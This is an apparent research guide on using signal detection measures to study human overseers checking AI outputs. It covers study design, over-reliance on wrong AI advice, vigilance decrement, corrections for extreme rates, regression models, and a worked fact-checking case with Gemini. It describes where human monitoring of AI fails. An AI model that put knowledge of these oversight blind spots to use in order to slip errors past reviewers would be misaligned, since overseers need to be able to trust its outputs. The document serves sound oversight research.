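Researchers can get the unaided baseline by asking each rater for a judgement, then showing the advice and letting the rater revise. They then know which items the rater first disagreed with the AI about, so they can calculate d′ for switching. But answering first can change how people use advice, as it apparently did in the arrest-prediction experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. If raters will normally see the advice and the item together, a study that makes them answer first measures a different procedure.

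Alternatively, a separate group can rate the same items without the AI. The assisted raters can then work as they would in practice, but nobody knows what any one of them would have said alone. For some datasets with this problem, Berger and colleagues estimated switching case by case, dividing the actual change between the groups by the largest possible change. For example, if 60% of unaided people give the AI's correct answer and 80% of assisted people do, half of the 40% who could have switched did so, and the hit rate is .50. They set the rate to zero where every unaided person already agreed with the AI, which lowers the average even though such cases provide no information about switching.

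Researchers need one of these baselines because the items an AI gets wrong are often harder for people too. If people working alone are right about 80% of the items the AI gets right, but only 60% of those it gets wrong, their answers already match 80% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice. An evaluator who collected only assisted ratings and found the same two rates might report 40% over-reliance even though the AI had no effect.

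Researchers can also deal with this confound by matching items so that unaided people are equally accurate where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Any difference between the two sets in the assisted ratings is then easier to attribute to the advice. But the items with correct advice will be harder than usual, so the hit rate may not apply in practice. Some items will also be included only because people in the pilot happened to do badly on them, and the next group will do better. An unaided group drawn from the same population avoids both problems.

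Researchers also have to decide whether the same people should work both with and without the assistant. Using the same people keeps differences in ability or in willingness to say yes from distorting the comparison. Nobody should rate the same item twice, so half of the raters get advice on one set of items and half on the other, and the order of the conditions also varies. Habits can still carry over from one condition to the next, which is a serious problem when the AI's reliability is what varies. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* therefore used different people for each level of reliability. In that 2025 experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI that was right 54% or 89% of the time and showed them its verdicts on whether statements were truthful.

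### Why accurate assistants are hard to study

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, give the usual approximation for the variance of d′, which Gourevitch and Galanter proposed in 1967. At the advice level it is

$$\text{Var}(d') \approx \frac{H(1-H)}{n_{\text{correct}}\,\varphi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{wrong}}\,\varphi(z(F))^2},$$

where the two n's are the numbers of ratings with correct and wrong advice, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The square root of the variance is the standard error of d′, and half of that is the standard error of c.

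Suppose a rater makes 50 ratings with an AI that is right 90% of the time, so 45 pieces of advice are correct and five are wrong. With a hit rate of .80 and a false-alarm rate of .40, d′ is 1.09. The correct advice contributes 0.05 to the variance of d′ and the wrong advice 0.32, which gives a standard error of 0.61. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 2.3, so the rater might have no discrimination or a great deal. If the rater followed one more piece of wrong advice, the false-alarm rate would rise to .60 and d′ would drop to 0.59.

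Adding more correct advice barely reduces the standard error, which would still be 0.57 with 450 correct pieces instead of 45. Splitting the original 50 ratings evenly between correct and wrong advice would reduce it to 0.38. The last column of the table gives roughly how many ratings each of two conditions needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in d′ at the 5% significance level.

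| Share of advice that is correct | Wrong advice in 50 ratings | Standard error of d′ | Ratings needed per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.61 | 1,150 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.46 | 660 |
| 70% | 15 | 0.41 | 520 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.38 | 460 |

Raising the share of wrong advice to 30% provides most of the improvement, and going up to 50% adds little more. With an assistant that is right 99% of the time, each condition would need about 10,000 ratings.

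These figures are only a guide. Suero and colleagues found in simulations that the formula can greatly overestimate the variance when applied to observed rates, and they recommend an exact method instead. With five pieces of wrong advice, a rater whose true rate of following such advice is .40 also has a 9% chance of following none or all of them, which makes d′ infinite unless the analyst applies a correction.

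The formula also treats every rating as independent, but ratings by the same person tend to be similar, and so do ratings of the same item. Researchers can allow for this by simulating the study in advance. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a statistical model to data from a pilot with 57 people, with whether each person had initially agreed with the AI as one of the variables. It then simulated studies of up to 500 people and found that 300 would give more than 80% power.

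The simulation has to focus on cases where the AI's advice is wrong. In the clinical study *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), each clinician saw only three cases with inaccurate predictions. The researchers based their sample size on those cases and aimed to recruit 250 clinicians, enough to detect a 10% fall in accuracy. Recruiting many people makes up for having few AI errors per person, but it can't show how well any individual discriminates.

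### Natural errors or planted ones

Researchers can raise the share of wrong advice by choosing items on which the AI erred, as Schemmer and colleagues did with hotel reviews. They can also invent wrong advice and show the same items with correct advice to some raters and wrong advice to others, so that the items are equally hard in both cases. But invented advice may be less convincing than the AI's own mistakes, or wrong in different ways, and Raees and Papangelis warn that people may respond differently to a simulated AI than to a real one.

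Research on debate often uses a comparison of this kind, called *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for an answer that researchers assign it. The answer is correct half the time, so researchers can study responses to correct and wrong advice with equal precision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, object that this design leaves out an important danger. Overseers may defer to an AI because they know it is usually right, but they have no such reason to defer to an AI that is wrong half the time.

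In signal detection terms, the objection is that planted errors move the rater's criterion. With a d′ of 1.1 and both kinds of error equally bad, a rater who adjusted fully to the error rate would follow 93% of the wrong advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time, but only 29% in a study where half the advice is wrong. Real raters do adjust, but less than that. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) describe a 1969 experiment in which people looked for rows of disks with one slightly larger disk. As the researchers raised the share of such rows from 2% to 36%, hits and false alarms both became more common, so people had become more willing to say yes.

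Psychologists who study *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events, have argued about this trade-off for decades. According to Klein and Feltmate, Don Norman thought experimenters should change their tasks so that people made more false alarms, because signal detection theory can't be applied without false alarms. Harry Jerison replied that this might remove the features that made the tasks worth studying.

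A study with two arms can estimate both d′ and the criterion, c. In one arm, about 30% of the advice is wrong, and researchers use it to estimate d′. In the other, errors occur at their natural rate. If d′ is the same in both arms, researchers can calculate c in the natural arm as d′/2 − z(H), where H is the share of correct advice that raters follow. That arm has plenty of correct advice from which to estimate H. For example, if d′ is 1.1 and raters in the natural arm follow 95% of the correct advice, c is −1.1 and they should follow about 71% of the wrong advice. The few errors in that arm provide a rough check on this prediction. Raters may look less closely when errors are rare, which would lower d′ in the natural arm and lead them to follow more wrong advice than predicted.

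### Instructions, feedback and the form of the answer

Researchers must also decide whether to tell raters what share of the advice is wrong. Telling them rules out ignorance of the base rate as the reason for a badly placed criterion. Saying nothing, or only that the AI is usually right, may be closer to real oversight, but raters will start from their own guess and may change their criterion as they notice errors. Researchers who choose this option should ask raters how often they think the AI was right, to distinguish a mistaken belief about the base rate from poor use of a correct one.

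Feedback after each item can change both quantities, because raters learn how often the AI is wrong and perhaps where it tends to be wrong. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports experiments in which people who received feedback while watching for rare signals had a higher d′ and a criterion that drifted less. Feedback is appropriate for studying what raters could achieve with training. Overseers seldom learn the truth about each output, so an estimate of their present performance should come from ratings made without feedback.

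A graded answer, such as a probability from 0 to 100%, is usually better than a plain yes or no because researchers can cut the scale at several points and get a pair of hit and false-alarm rates from each. This matters most when the two bell curves have unequal widths, because d′ from a single pair then changes with the criterion. In simulations by Levi and colleagues, the rate of false findings of a difference in discrimination rose with the number of trials, in some cases to 100%, because the extra trials gave a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Their preferred measure, which uses several points, kept the rate at 5% when the curves were normal. If the real task ends in a yes-or-no decision, researchers can ask for that first and then for the rater's confidence.

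The choice of items affects precision too. Klein and Feltmate repeat advice from 1970 to aim for a d′ between 1 and 2 and a false-alarm rate above 2%, since rates close to 0 or 1 are hard to estimate. Including sound outputs that look suspicious helps keep rates away from these extremes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors.

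### Experiments on checking a language model's answers

Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues started from this result and reanalysed 399 of the attempts at factual exam questions. People who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and people did best when they didn't consult the model at all. This suggested that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, rather than questioning it to work out when it was wrong. Message counts did not predict accuracy on questions about long stories that people had no time to finish, where they had little knowledge of their own to use.

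Someone with that strategy can beat the AI without evaluating any of its arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, while the AI is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would be right 65% of the time alone and 82.5% of the time with the AI. If a later AI knows everything the person knows, all its errors fall on questions where the person defers, and the advantage disappears. The message counts fit this explanation but don't prove it, since people may also have sent more messages about harder questions. Recording a first judgement on every question would give a more direct test.

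Recchia and colleagues did record first judgements in their own experiments. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each one with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. According to the longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), people were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the AI's 75%.

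Based on the published totals, people ended up agreeing with about 82% of the AI's correct answers and 63% of its wrong ones, so d′ was about 0.6 and c about −0.6. If their unaided accuracy was 55% both on questions the AI got right and on those it got wrong, the baseline d′ was 0.25, so they had become somewhat more selective. The AI contributed to this improvement, however. In 20 of the 72 cases where people were right although the AI's original answer was wrong, the AI argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

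Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong, and they moved less towards its answers overall, but the reduction was not clearly greater for wrong answers than for correct ones. A stricter criterion could produce that pattern, but in the equal-width model it should also have lowered their overall accuracy, because people who score below the AI's 75% are already rejecting too much advice. Their accuracy was 73%, against 69% without the arguments. This is weak evidence of better discrimination, since the difference in improvement between the groups was not significant and each person saw only one wrong answer.

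In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability for the answer, saw GPT-4's answer, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a third. The researchers told them that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time"; it answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. One group also received AI-written suggestions on what to research. This group was right 73% of the time and the control group 74%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups moved towards the AI's wrong answers by similar amounts, but the group with suggestions moved less towards its correct ones. If that exploratory result holds up, the suggestions made people less selective about when to follow the AI, which is worse than making them more cautious overall.

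People in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, and several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. But no group did the research without first seeing the AI's answer. Some of the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have led people to misleading material online, so a group researching without the AI's answer would show how much of the rise in confidence was due to the advice.

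The sample size was also better suited to overall accuracy than to d′. Recchia and colleagues planned for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four correct answers out of 48. If a method helped people only when the AI was wrong, all four would have to come from the 12 questions where it was wrong, so the over-reliance rate would have to fall by 33 percentage points. The 106 participants gave over 1,200 ratings of wrong advice, but these all concerned the same 12 mistakes. The probabilities people gave to the correct answers varied about three times as much between questions as between participants. Adding questions with wrong AI answers would therefore have helped more than adding participants.

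### How long a session should last

People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes. Researchers long disputed whether this *vigilance decrement* is a loss of discrimination or a rising criterion. A drop in both hits and false alarms would point to a rising criterion. But people in these tasks often make so few false alarms that the rate can't drop much further, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*.

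For example, suppose an observer's d′ stays at 3 while the criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. The hit rate falls from .69 to .50, and the false-alarm rate falls from .006 to .001. In 100 trials without a signal, the analyst will probably see no false alarms at either criterion. If the analyst replaces both zeros with .005, d′ appears to fall from 3.1 to 2.6. An advice-level study can have the same problem at the other extreme, when raters accept nearly all the correct advice.

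Several recent studies avoid this difficulty by varying how obvious the signal is. Missing even an obvious signal points to a *lapse* in attention, whereas a loss of discrimination makes people's responses differ less between weak and strong signals. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, Román-Caballero and co-authors reanalysed an attention test taken by 553 people. Over time, the criterion and the number of lapses changed, but discrimination did not. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reached the same conclusion with 356 people, using a fast task designed to make a loss of discrimination more likely.

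The evidence is mixed. In the experiments on periodic feedback, d′ fell substantially during an 18-minute task among people who received no feedback. Lapses may explain some of that fall, because guessing on some trials lowers a person's measured d′ even if their discrimination on the others is unchanged.

Most of these tasks involve a simple visual judgement every second or two, so they are a poor guide to how quickly people tire when checking sentences or plans. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, uses a slightly closer task, in which participants judged from four three-digit numbers whether a reading was abnormal. Lapses became more common, but people also estimated the numbers more precisely, and the net effect was small.

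A long session is therefore more likely to distort the criterion than to reduce discrimination, and if the assisted ratings always come last, researchers could mistake the drift for an effect of the AI. They can prevent this by mixing the conditions throughout the session or varying their order between raters. They should also record the position of each item to compare early and late ratings, and can spread a few obvious flaws evenly through the session to detect lapses. Breaks help too. In the first vigilance experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call restored performance, while urging people to concentrate did not. If the measured criterion is meant to describe deployment, the study's sessions and breaks should be as long as those of the real job.

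## Computing the estimates and checking the model behind them

Researchers can calculate d′ and c from the ratings in a spreadsheet. Most of the work is checking whether the data support the estimates, because the formulas return plausible numbers even when the data don't.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose a rater checks 40 outputs alone and another 40 with an assistant, and half of each set is flawed.

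| | Alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs rejected | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Corrected hit rate | 14.5/21 = .690 | 20.5/21 = .976 |
| Corrected false-alarm rate | 4.5/21 = .214 | 6.5/21 = .310 |
| d′ (95% interval) | 1.29 (0.4 to 2.1) | 2.48 (1.2 to 3.8) |
| c (95% interval) | 0.15 (−0.3 to 0.6) | −0.74 (−1.4 to −0.1) |

With the assistant, the rater caught every flaw, so the hit rate is 1 and z(1) is infinite. The usual solution is the *log-linear rule*, in which the analyst adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, and therefore 1 to each total, before calculating the rates. The analyst does this in both conditions, even for rates that were already usable, to treat all the data the same way.

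Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared this rule with a common alternative that replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases behind the rate, and leaves all other rates unchanged. In simulations with 10,000 runs per setting, the log-linear rule usually came closer to the true d′. On average it never overestimated d′, whereas the alternative could err in either direction. The correction barely changes d′ when rates are moderate. In an example of Landy's, with 47 hits in 60 cases and 21 false alarms in another 60, it lowers d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

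The intervals in the table come from applying the variance formula in the previous section to the corrected rates, and they treat every rating as independent. For a whole study, a *bootstrap* is better. The analyst draws raters at random with replacement, as many as took part, and does the same separately for the flawed items and the sound ones. The analyst then keeps every rating that a drawn rater gave to a drawn item, counts it once for each time that pair occurs in the draw, and recalculates d′, c and the differences between conditions. After several thousand repetitions, the interval for each quantity is the middle 95% of its results.

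Both raters and items need resampling because a new study would have different raters and different items. Resampling individual ratings from Recchia and colleagues' main experiment would treat 12 AI mistakes as more than 1,200 separate ones and give a much narrower interval than the data justify.

In the worked example, d′ rose by 1.19 with the assistant (95% interval −0.4 to 2.8) and the criterion fell by 0.89 (0.1 to 1.7). The data don't show that discrimination stayed the same, because they are compatible with both no improvement and a very large one. An evaluator who looked only at significance would miss this and report that the assistant changed the rater's bias but not discrimination. Small studies will often find a significant change in bias but not in discrimination, because the standard error of c is half that of d′. To claim that discrimination did not change, an evaluator should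 decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say 0.3, and then show that the whole interval lies between −0.3 and +0.3.

### When a rate reaches 100%

If the rater had missed one of the 20 flaws with the assistant's help, d′ would have been 1.96 instead of 2.48. When a rater misses nothing, the corrected z(H) depends only on the number of flawed outputs, so the estimate reflects the size of the study more than the rater's ability. The corrected z(H) is 1.7 for 10 flawed outputs, 2.1 for 30 and 2.6 for 100.

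The amount added is also a matter of convention. Brown and White, in *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability*, call such corrections arbitrary and calculate how a range of them affects the estimates. An analyst can run a simple version of this check by adding 0.25 or 1 to each count instead of 0.5. In the example, raising the amount from 0.25 to 1 lowers d′ from 1.33 to 1.22 without the assistant and from 2.76 to 2.16 with it, so the estimate with the assistant depends much more on the choice of correction.

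The problem is worse when both conditions are at the ceiling, as happened in one study of people overseeing an AI. Suppose raters catch 95% of flaws in the long run under one arrangement and 99% under another. With the same false-alarm rate, their true d′ values differ by 0.68. But with 20 flawed outputs, a rater has a 36% chance of catching every flaw under the first arrangement and an 82% chance under the second. If raters in both arrangements catch every flaw, their corrected estimates are identical, and the study would find no change in discrimination because the test was too easy to show one. The bootstrap can't reveal this problem, because resamples of data with no misses also contain no misses.

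Ceilings can create false differences as well as hide real ones. Hautus simulated an observer with a true d′ of 1 who said yes to 95% of the cases without a signal. Over 100 trials, the average estimate under the 1/(2N) rule was only 0.56, and biases were substantial under either rule. At the advice level, this observer corresponds to a rater who agrees with almost everything. An assistant that only made people more willing to agree could therefore appear to have greatly reduced their discrimination. Further simulations in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) showed that the number of trials, the sample size, the variance in the sample and the difficulty of the task can also distort d′.

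Harder items, more cases or graded answers can supply information that is missing from the ratings, but no correction can. The analyst should report how many raters had a rate of exactly 0 or 1.

### Pooling raters with different criteria

Adding up all the raters' counts and calculating a single d′ can avoid empty cells, but it can also make the estimate too low. Anita and Bob, the two raters from the first section, each have a d′ of 1.81. If they rate equal numbers of sentences, their pooled hit rate is .79 and their pooled false-alarm rate is .195, which gives a d′ of 1.67.

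In pooled counts, a difference between two people's thresholds looks the same as noise in the evidence. If the raters all have the same d′ and their criteria follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, then

$$d'_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

With a d′ of 1.5 and a σ of 0.75, the pooled figure is 1.2. Training that brought all raters to the same threshold would raise it to 1.5, and an evaluator would mistake the more uniform thresholds for better discrimination. An assistant could lower the pooled figure if some raters copied it and others ignored it.

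This problem shows up as a pooled d′ below the average of the raters' individual values. Averaging the individual values avoids it, but each rater then needs enough cases for a usable estimate, and the corrections for small counts bias the estimates. The regression described below, which estimates group and individual values together, is usually the best compromise.

### When the two curves have different widths

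The assumption of equally wide curves may well be false when people check AI outputs, because some flaws are glaring and others almost invisible. Suppose the evidence for sound outputs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while for flawed outputs both the mean and the standard deviation are 1.25. At a threshold k,

$$z(F) = -k, \qquad z(H) = \frac{1.25-k}{1.25} = 1 - 0.8k,$$

and subtracting gives a computed d′ of 1 + 0.2k. The threshold is now part of the supposed measure of discrimination. If a rater lowers it from 1.0 to −0.5, and nothing else changes, the computed d′ falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

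Confidence ratings can reveal this, but a single pair of rates can't, since any pair fits some equal-width model exactly. If the rater answers on a five-point scale from "surely sound" to "surely flawed", the analyst first counts only "surely flawed" as a yes, then adds "probably flawed", and so on down the scale. This gives four points on one ROC curve.

| Answers counted as "yes" | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d′ | d_a |
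|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely flawed | 1.75 | .04 | .34 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| Probably flawed or above | 1.0 | .16 | .58 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Unsure or above | 0.25 | .40 | .79 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Anything but surely sound | −0.5 | .69 | .92 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

If we plot z(H) against z(F), normal curves give a straight line whose slope s is the standard deviation for sound outputs divided by that for flawed ones. Here s is 0.8. A slope of 1 would have meant equal widths and a constant d′. The last column uses the slope to correct for the difference:

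$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr].$$

This is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. When s is 1, it equals d′.

Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, in *Stop using d′ and start using da*, tested $d_a$ on simulated memory experiments in which participants changed only their criterion. $d_a$ usually kept the rate of false findings of a difference in discrimination near the expected 5%, even where d′ produced one in every run. But the rate for $d_a$ rose to about 10% with 100 participants and only 64 trials per condition, because each participant's slope was estimated too imprecisely. It was also too high when many participants had to be excluded for having fewer than three usable points, and when the curves weren't normal.

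Researchers have found an average slope of 0.8 for recognition memory, with individual slopes ranging from 0.5 to above 1. The slope for checking AI outputs could be different, so an analyst should estimate it from the ratings.

The area under the ROC curve also summarises all the points. For normal curves it equals Φ($d_a$/√2), which is .78 here. Analysts often join the observed points with straight lines instead, to avoid assuming a shape. The lines miss some of the area under the curve, and how much they miss depends on where the points lie. The four points in the table give an area of .77, but the two strictest alone give .73. The area computed this way can therefore still change with the criterion, as Levi and colleagues also warn. Hautus points out another advantage of ratings, which is that the analyst can often merge an empty category with its neighbour instead of applying a correction.

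### Conclusions that the wrong curve produced

Mistakes about the shape of the ROC curve have misled entire fields, and Levi and colleagues give police line-ups as an example. Psychologists used to score line-ups by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. On that score, in 72 tests with about 13,000 witnesses, people did better when they saw the photographs one at a time rather than all at once. About a third of police precincts in the United States came to use that method.

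The ratio measures discrimination only if the ROC curve is a straight line through the bottom left corner. If the line is curved, the ratio rises whenever people become less willing to choose. Bob's ratio is 7.6 and Anita's is 3.0, although their d′ is the same. When researchers plotted full curves from witnesses' confidence, they found no advantage to showing photographs one at a time and some evidence that it was worse. Witnesses shown photographs this way had only been more reluctant to pick anyone.

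Psychologists studying reasoning made a similar mistake. People are much more likely to call an argument valid when they believe its conclusion. They accept about 70% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and about 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Psychologists subtracted false-alarm rates from hit rates, found a larger difference for unbelievable conclusions, and spent about 30 years explaining why people reason better about them. Confidence ratings later showed that both kinds of argument fall on the same ROC curve, so belief had shifted the criterion without changing the quality of reasoning. Collecting more of the same kind of data would not have exposed either mistake, because both results replicated very well.

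### One regression for both quantities

An analyst can estimate discrimination and bias in both conditions with a single *probit* regression, which models z of the probability of a yes. Let *truth* be +½ for a flawed output and −½ for a sound one, and let *condition* be 1 with the assistant and 0 without it. The model is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \Phi\bigl(\beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{truth} + \beta_2\,\text{condition} + \beta_3\,\text{truth}\times\text{condition}\bigr).$$

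Without the assistant, z(H) is β₀ + β₁/2 and z(F) is β₀ − β₁/2. Their difference, β₁, is the unaided d′, and their average, β₀, is −c. With the assistant, the difference becomes β₁ + β₃ and the average becomes β₀ + β₂. The interaction β₃ is therefore the change in d′, and β₂ is the change in c with its sign reversed. For the rater in the worked example, the corrected rates give a β₃ of 1.19 and a β₂ of 0.89.

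The ±½ coding matters because many programs code truth as 0 and 1 by default, which leaves the interaction the same but makes β₂ the change in z(F) alone. In the example, β₂ would be 0.29, and an analyst who read that as the change in bias would miss two-thirds of the shift. In an advice-level analysis, truth records whether the advice was correct, and β₃ is the change from the unaided baseline if the unaided ratings are scored against the same advice.

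To allow for differences between raters and between items, the analyst adds *random effects*, which let each of them depart from the average. In the notation that R packages use, the model is

`yes ~ truth * condition + (truth * condition | rater) + (condition | item)`

*Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) fits the version with random effects for people to data from a memory test that 48 people took. The average d′ was 1.17, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 1.29, and the criteria had a standard deviation of 0.34 between people. Pooling everyone's answers would have lowered d′ only to about 1.1, according to the pooling formula, so pooling has little effect when people are this similar. The model also pulls extreme individual estimates towards the group average, which keeps them finite for people who made no false alarms. The tutorial also extends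 the method to confidence ratings and to curves of unequal width.

Including random effects for items puts d′ on a different scale, making it larger than the d′ computed from the counts. This happens because the model treats some of the variation in evidence as a fixed property of each item, so d′ is divided by less noise. An analyst can convert it back to the ordinary scale by dividing by √(1 + v), where v is the variance of the item effects. For example, a d′ of 1.5 with a v of 0.5625 becomes 1.2.

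Researchers often fit a logistic regression instead, with a correct rating as the outcome. If condition is the only predictor, the model has the same weakness as overall accuracy. Adding a term for whether the AI was right brings back the missing information, but the terms trade places. At the advice level,

$$z(\text{accuracy when the AI is right}) = \tfrac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(\text{accuracy when it is wrong}) = \tfrac{d'}{2} + c.$$

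The average of the two z-scores is half of d′, and their difference is −2c. So with ±½ coding for the AI's correctness, the main effect of condition reflects the change in discrimination, and the interaction between condition and correctness reflects the change in bias. If an interface raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong, a significant interaction shows that people became more willing to follow the AI. A logistic model uses log-odds instead of z, so its coefficients are on a different scale, but they separate discrimination from bias in the same way.

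### When the reference labels are wrong

Every estimate so far depends on knowing which outputs are flawed. Suppose a rater has a true d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, but 5% of the items in each row of the table belong in the other row. The measured d′ is then 1.74, or 1.50 if the share is 10%. Label errors lower the measured d′ more for better raters, so they also make real differences between arrangements look smaller.

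Errors in the reference labels distort the estimates most when the assistant is usually right. If an assistant is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no items and a random 3% of the labels are wrong, about 77 pieces of advice will be counted as wrong, although more than a third of them are correct. A rater who follows 95% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice will appear to follow 60% of the wrong advice. The measured d′ drops from 1.90 to 1.37, and much of the apparent over-reliance comes from raters following correct advice that was mislabeled as wrong.

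The remedy that takes the least work is to have experts who haven't seen the advice recheck every item on which the AI and the label disagree. They should also recheck a random sample of the other items. If the AI and the labeller trusted the same bad source, they will agree on a wrong answer, and copying the AI will be counted as a success.

Some items have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study items for which one rater could reasonably give several ratings, such as a comment that is toxic under one reading of the guidelines and harmless under another. If the form allows only one answer, two people who view the comment the same way may give opposite answers. A signal detection analysis would show this as a difference in criterion, or as errors by whichever of them disagreed with the label. Guerdan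 and colleagues prove that single answers aren't enough to determine which ratings people would have accepted unless the instructions specify how to resolve such cases.

The researchers tested the consequences on 11 rating tasks, with eight language models acting as judges. Choosing a judge by its agreement with people's single answers gave results as much as 30% worse than choosing by all the ratings people found reasonable. On one toxicity task, the best judge ranked seventh of eight by agreement with single answers. These figures depend partly on assumptions. The datasets contained only single human answers, so the researchers had to simulate which other answers people would have accepted.

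Their first recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and define exactly when to use it. Failing that, researchers can ask raters to tick every answer they find reasonable. If raters have already given single answers, collecting both kinds of answer for about 100 items recovers most of what was lost. The method covers ratings with a fixed set of options, not continuous scores.

An item that could defensibly be labelled either flawed or sound belongs in neither row of the table used to calculate d′. An analyst can calculate d′ three times, first leaving these items out, then labelling them all flawed, then labelling them all sound. If the comparison between conditions comes out the same each time, it doesn't depend on which of these labels the disputed items get. The figure without disputed items covers only clear cases, so it will usually overstate how well raters do on the full range of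 outputs.

### Judgements that are not yes or no

Raters who choose the better of two responses tend to favour one position, as Landy notes, although researchers often describe the task as free of bias because nobody can lean towards "yes". If the signal is defined as "the second response is better", c measures this positional preference, as it does for speaking order in a debate. After the usual division by √2, a d′ of 1 corresponds to picking the better response in 76% of pairs. However, choosing between two responses doesn't show where a rater's threshold for acceptance lies. A rater who reliably picks the safer of two dangerous plans might still approve both, so an oversight study should also ask whether each one is acceptable.

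Ordered categories, such as quality from 1 to 5, need one fewer threshold than there are categories, and a separate distance for each level of true quality. A cumulative probit model, also used for confidence ratings, estimates both the thresholds and the distances. Categories with no order, such as "false", "misleading" and "unsupported", don't lie on a single axis of evidence. The simplest solution is to ask a yes-or-no question about each property and calculate a d′ for each.

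Written critiques are harder to score, because a reviewer can reject a flawed output for a flaw it doesn't have. Counting that as a hit gives the reviewer credit for a lucky guess. Correct rejections are also hard to count, because a text has no fixed number of places where a reviewer could have complained and didn't. Researchers can fill all four cells by planting known flaws, choosing comparable sound passages, and scoring each passage as a separate case. Radiologists face the same problem when they mark suspicious spots on a scan, and they plot the share of real lesions found against the number of false marks per image. For critiques, the same plot would show the share of real flaws found against the number of false complaints per output.

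## A worked case: fact-checking with an AI assistant at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues published detailed enough figures from their fact-checking study to calculate d′ and c for three groups of raters. The study suits the method because raters effectively gave yes-or-no answers, and an unaided group judged the same sentences.

### The sentences the AI was unsure about

The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format, and took the most common verdict as the AI's rating. Its *confidence* was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. Since every verdict was either "accurate" or "inaccurate", confidence could not fall below 50%.

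Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was more accurate than people working alone, but its accuracy dropped more than theirs on the sentences it was unsure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore tried *hybridisation*, using people's ratings for the low-confidence sentences and the AI's for the rest. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

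In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were ready, Bridgers (2024) described the set-up as a sandwich, in which the AI is better than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. But on the 280 sentences, the raters were better than the AI. The researchers did not know whether people would benefit from an assistant that was worse at the task than they were.

### Ten ways of showing the same fact-check

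To find out, they divided raters into ten separate groups. One group worked without the AI, and eight saw different parts of its output: the search results, the *evidence* (quotations the AI had selected from those results), its reasoning about each claim, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a debate, which consisted of two full fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Each group had about 72 people, who each rated around 36 sentences.

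Only the format that showed raters the search results and evidence significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% for unaided raters to 73.3%. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict reached 69.8%, which was not significantly better than working alone.

The researchers then split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with either the confidence score or the evidence and reasoning were less accurate than the unaided group, which the researchers counted as over-reliance. Raters who saw only the verdict showed no statistically significant drop in accuracy.

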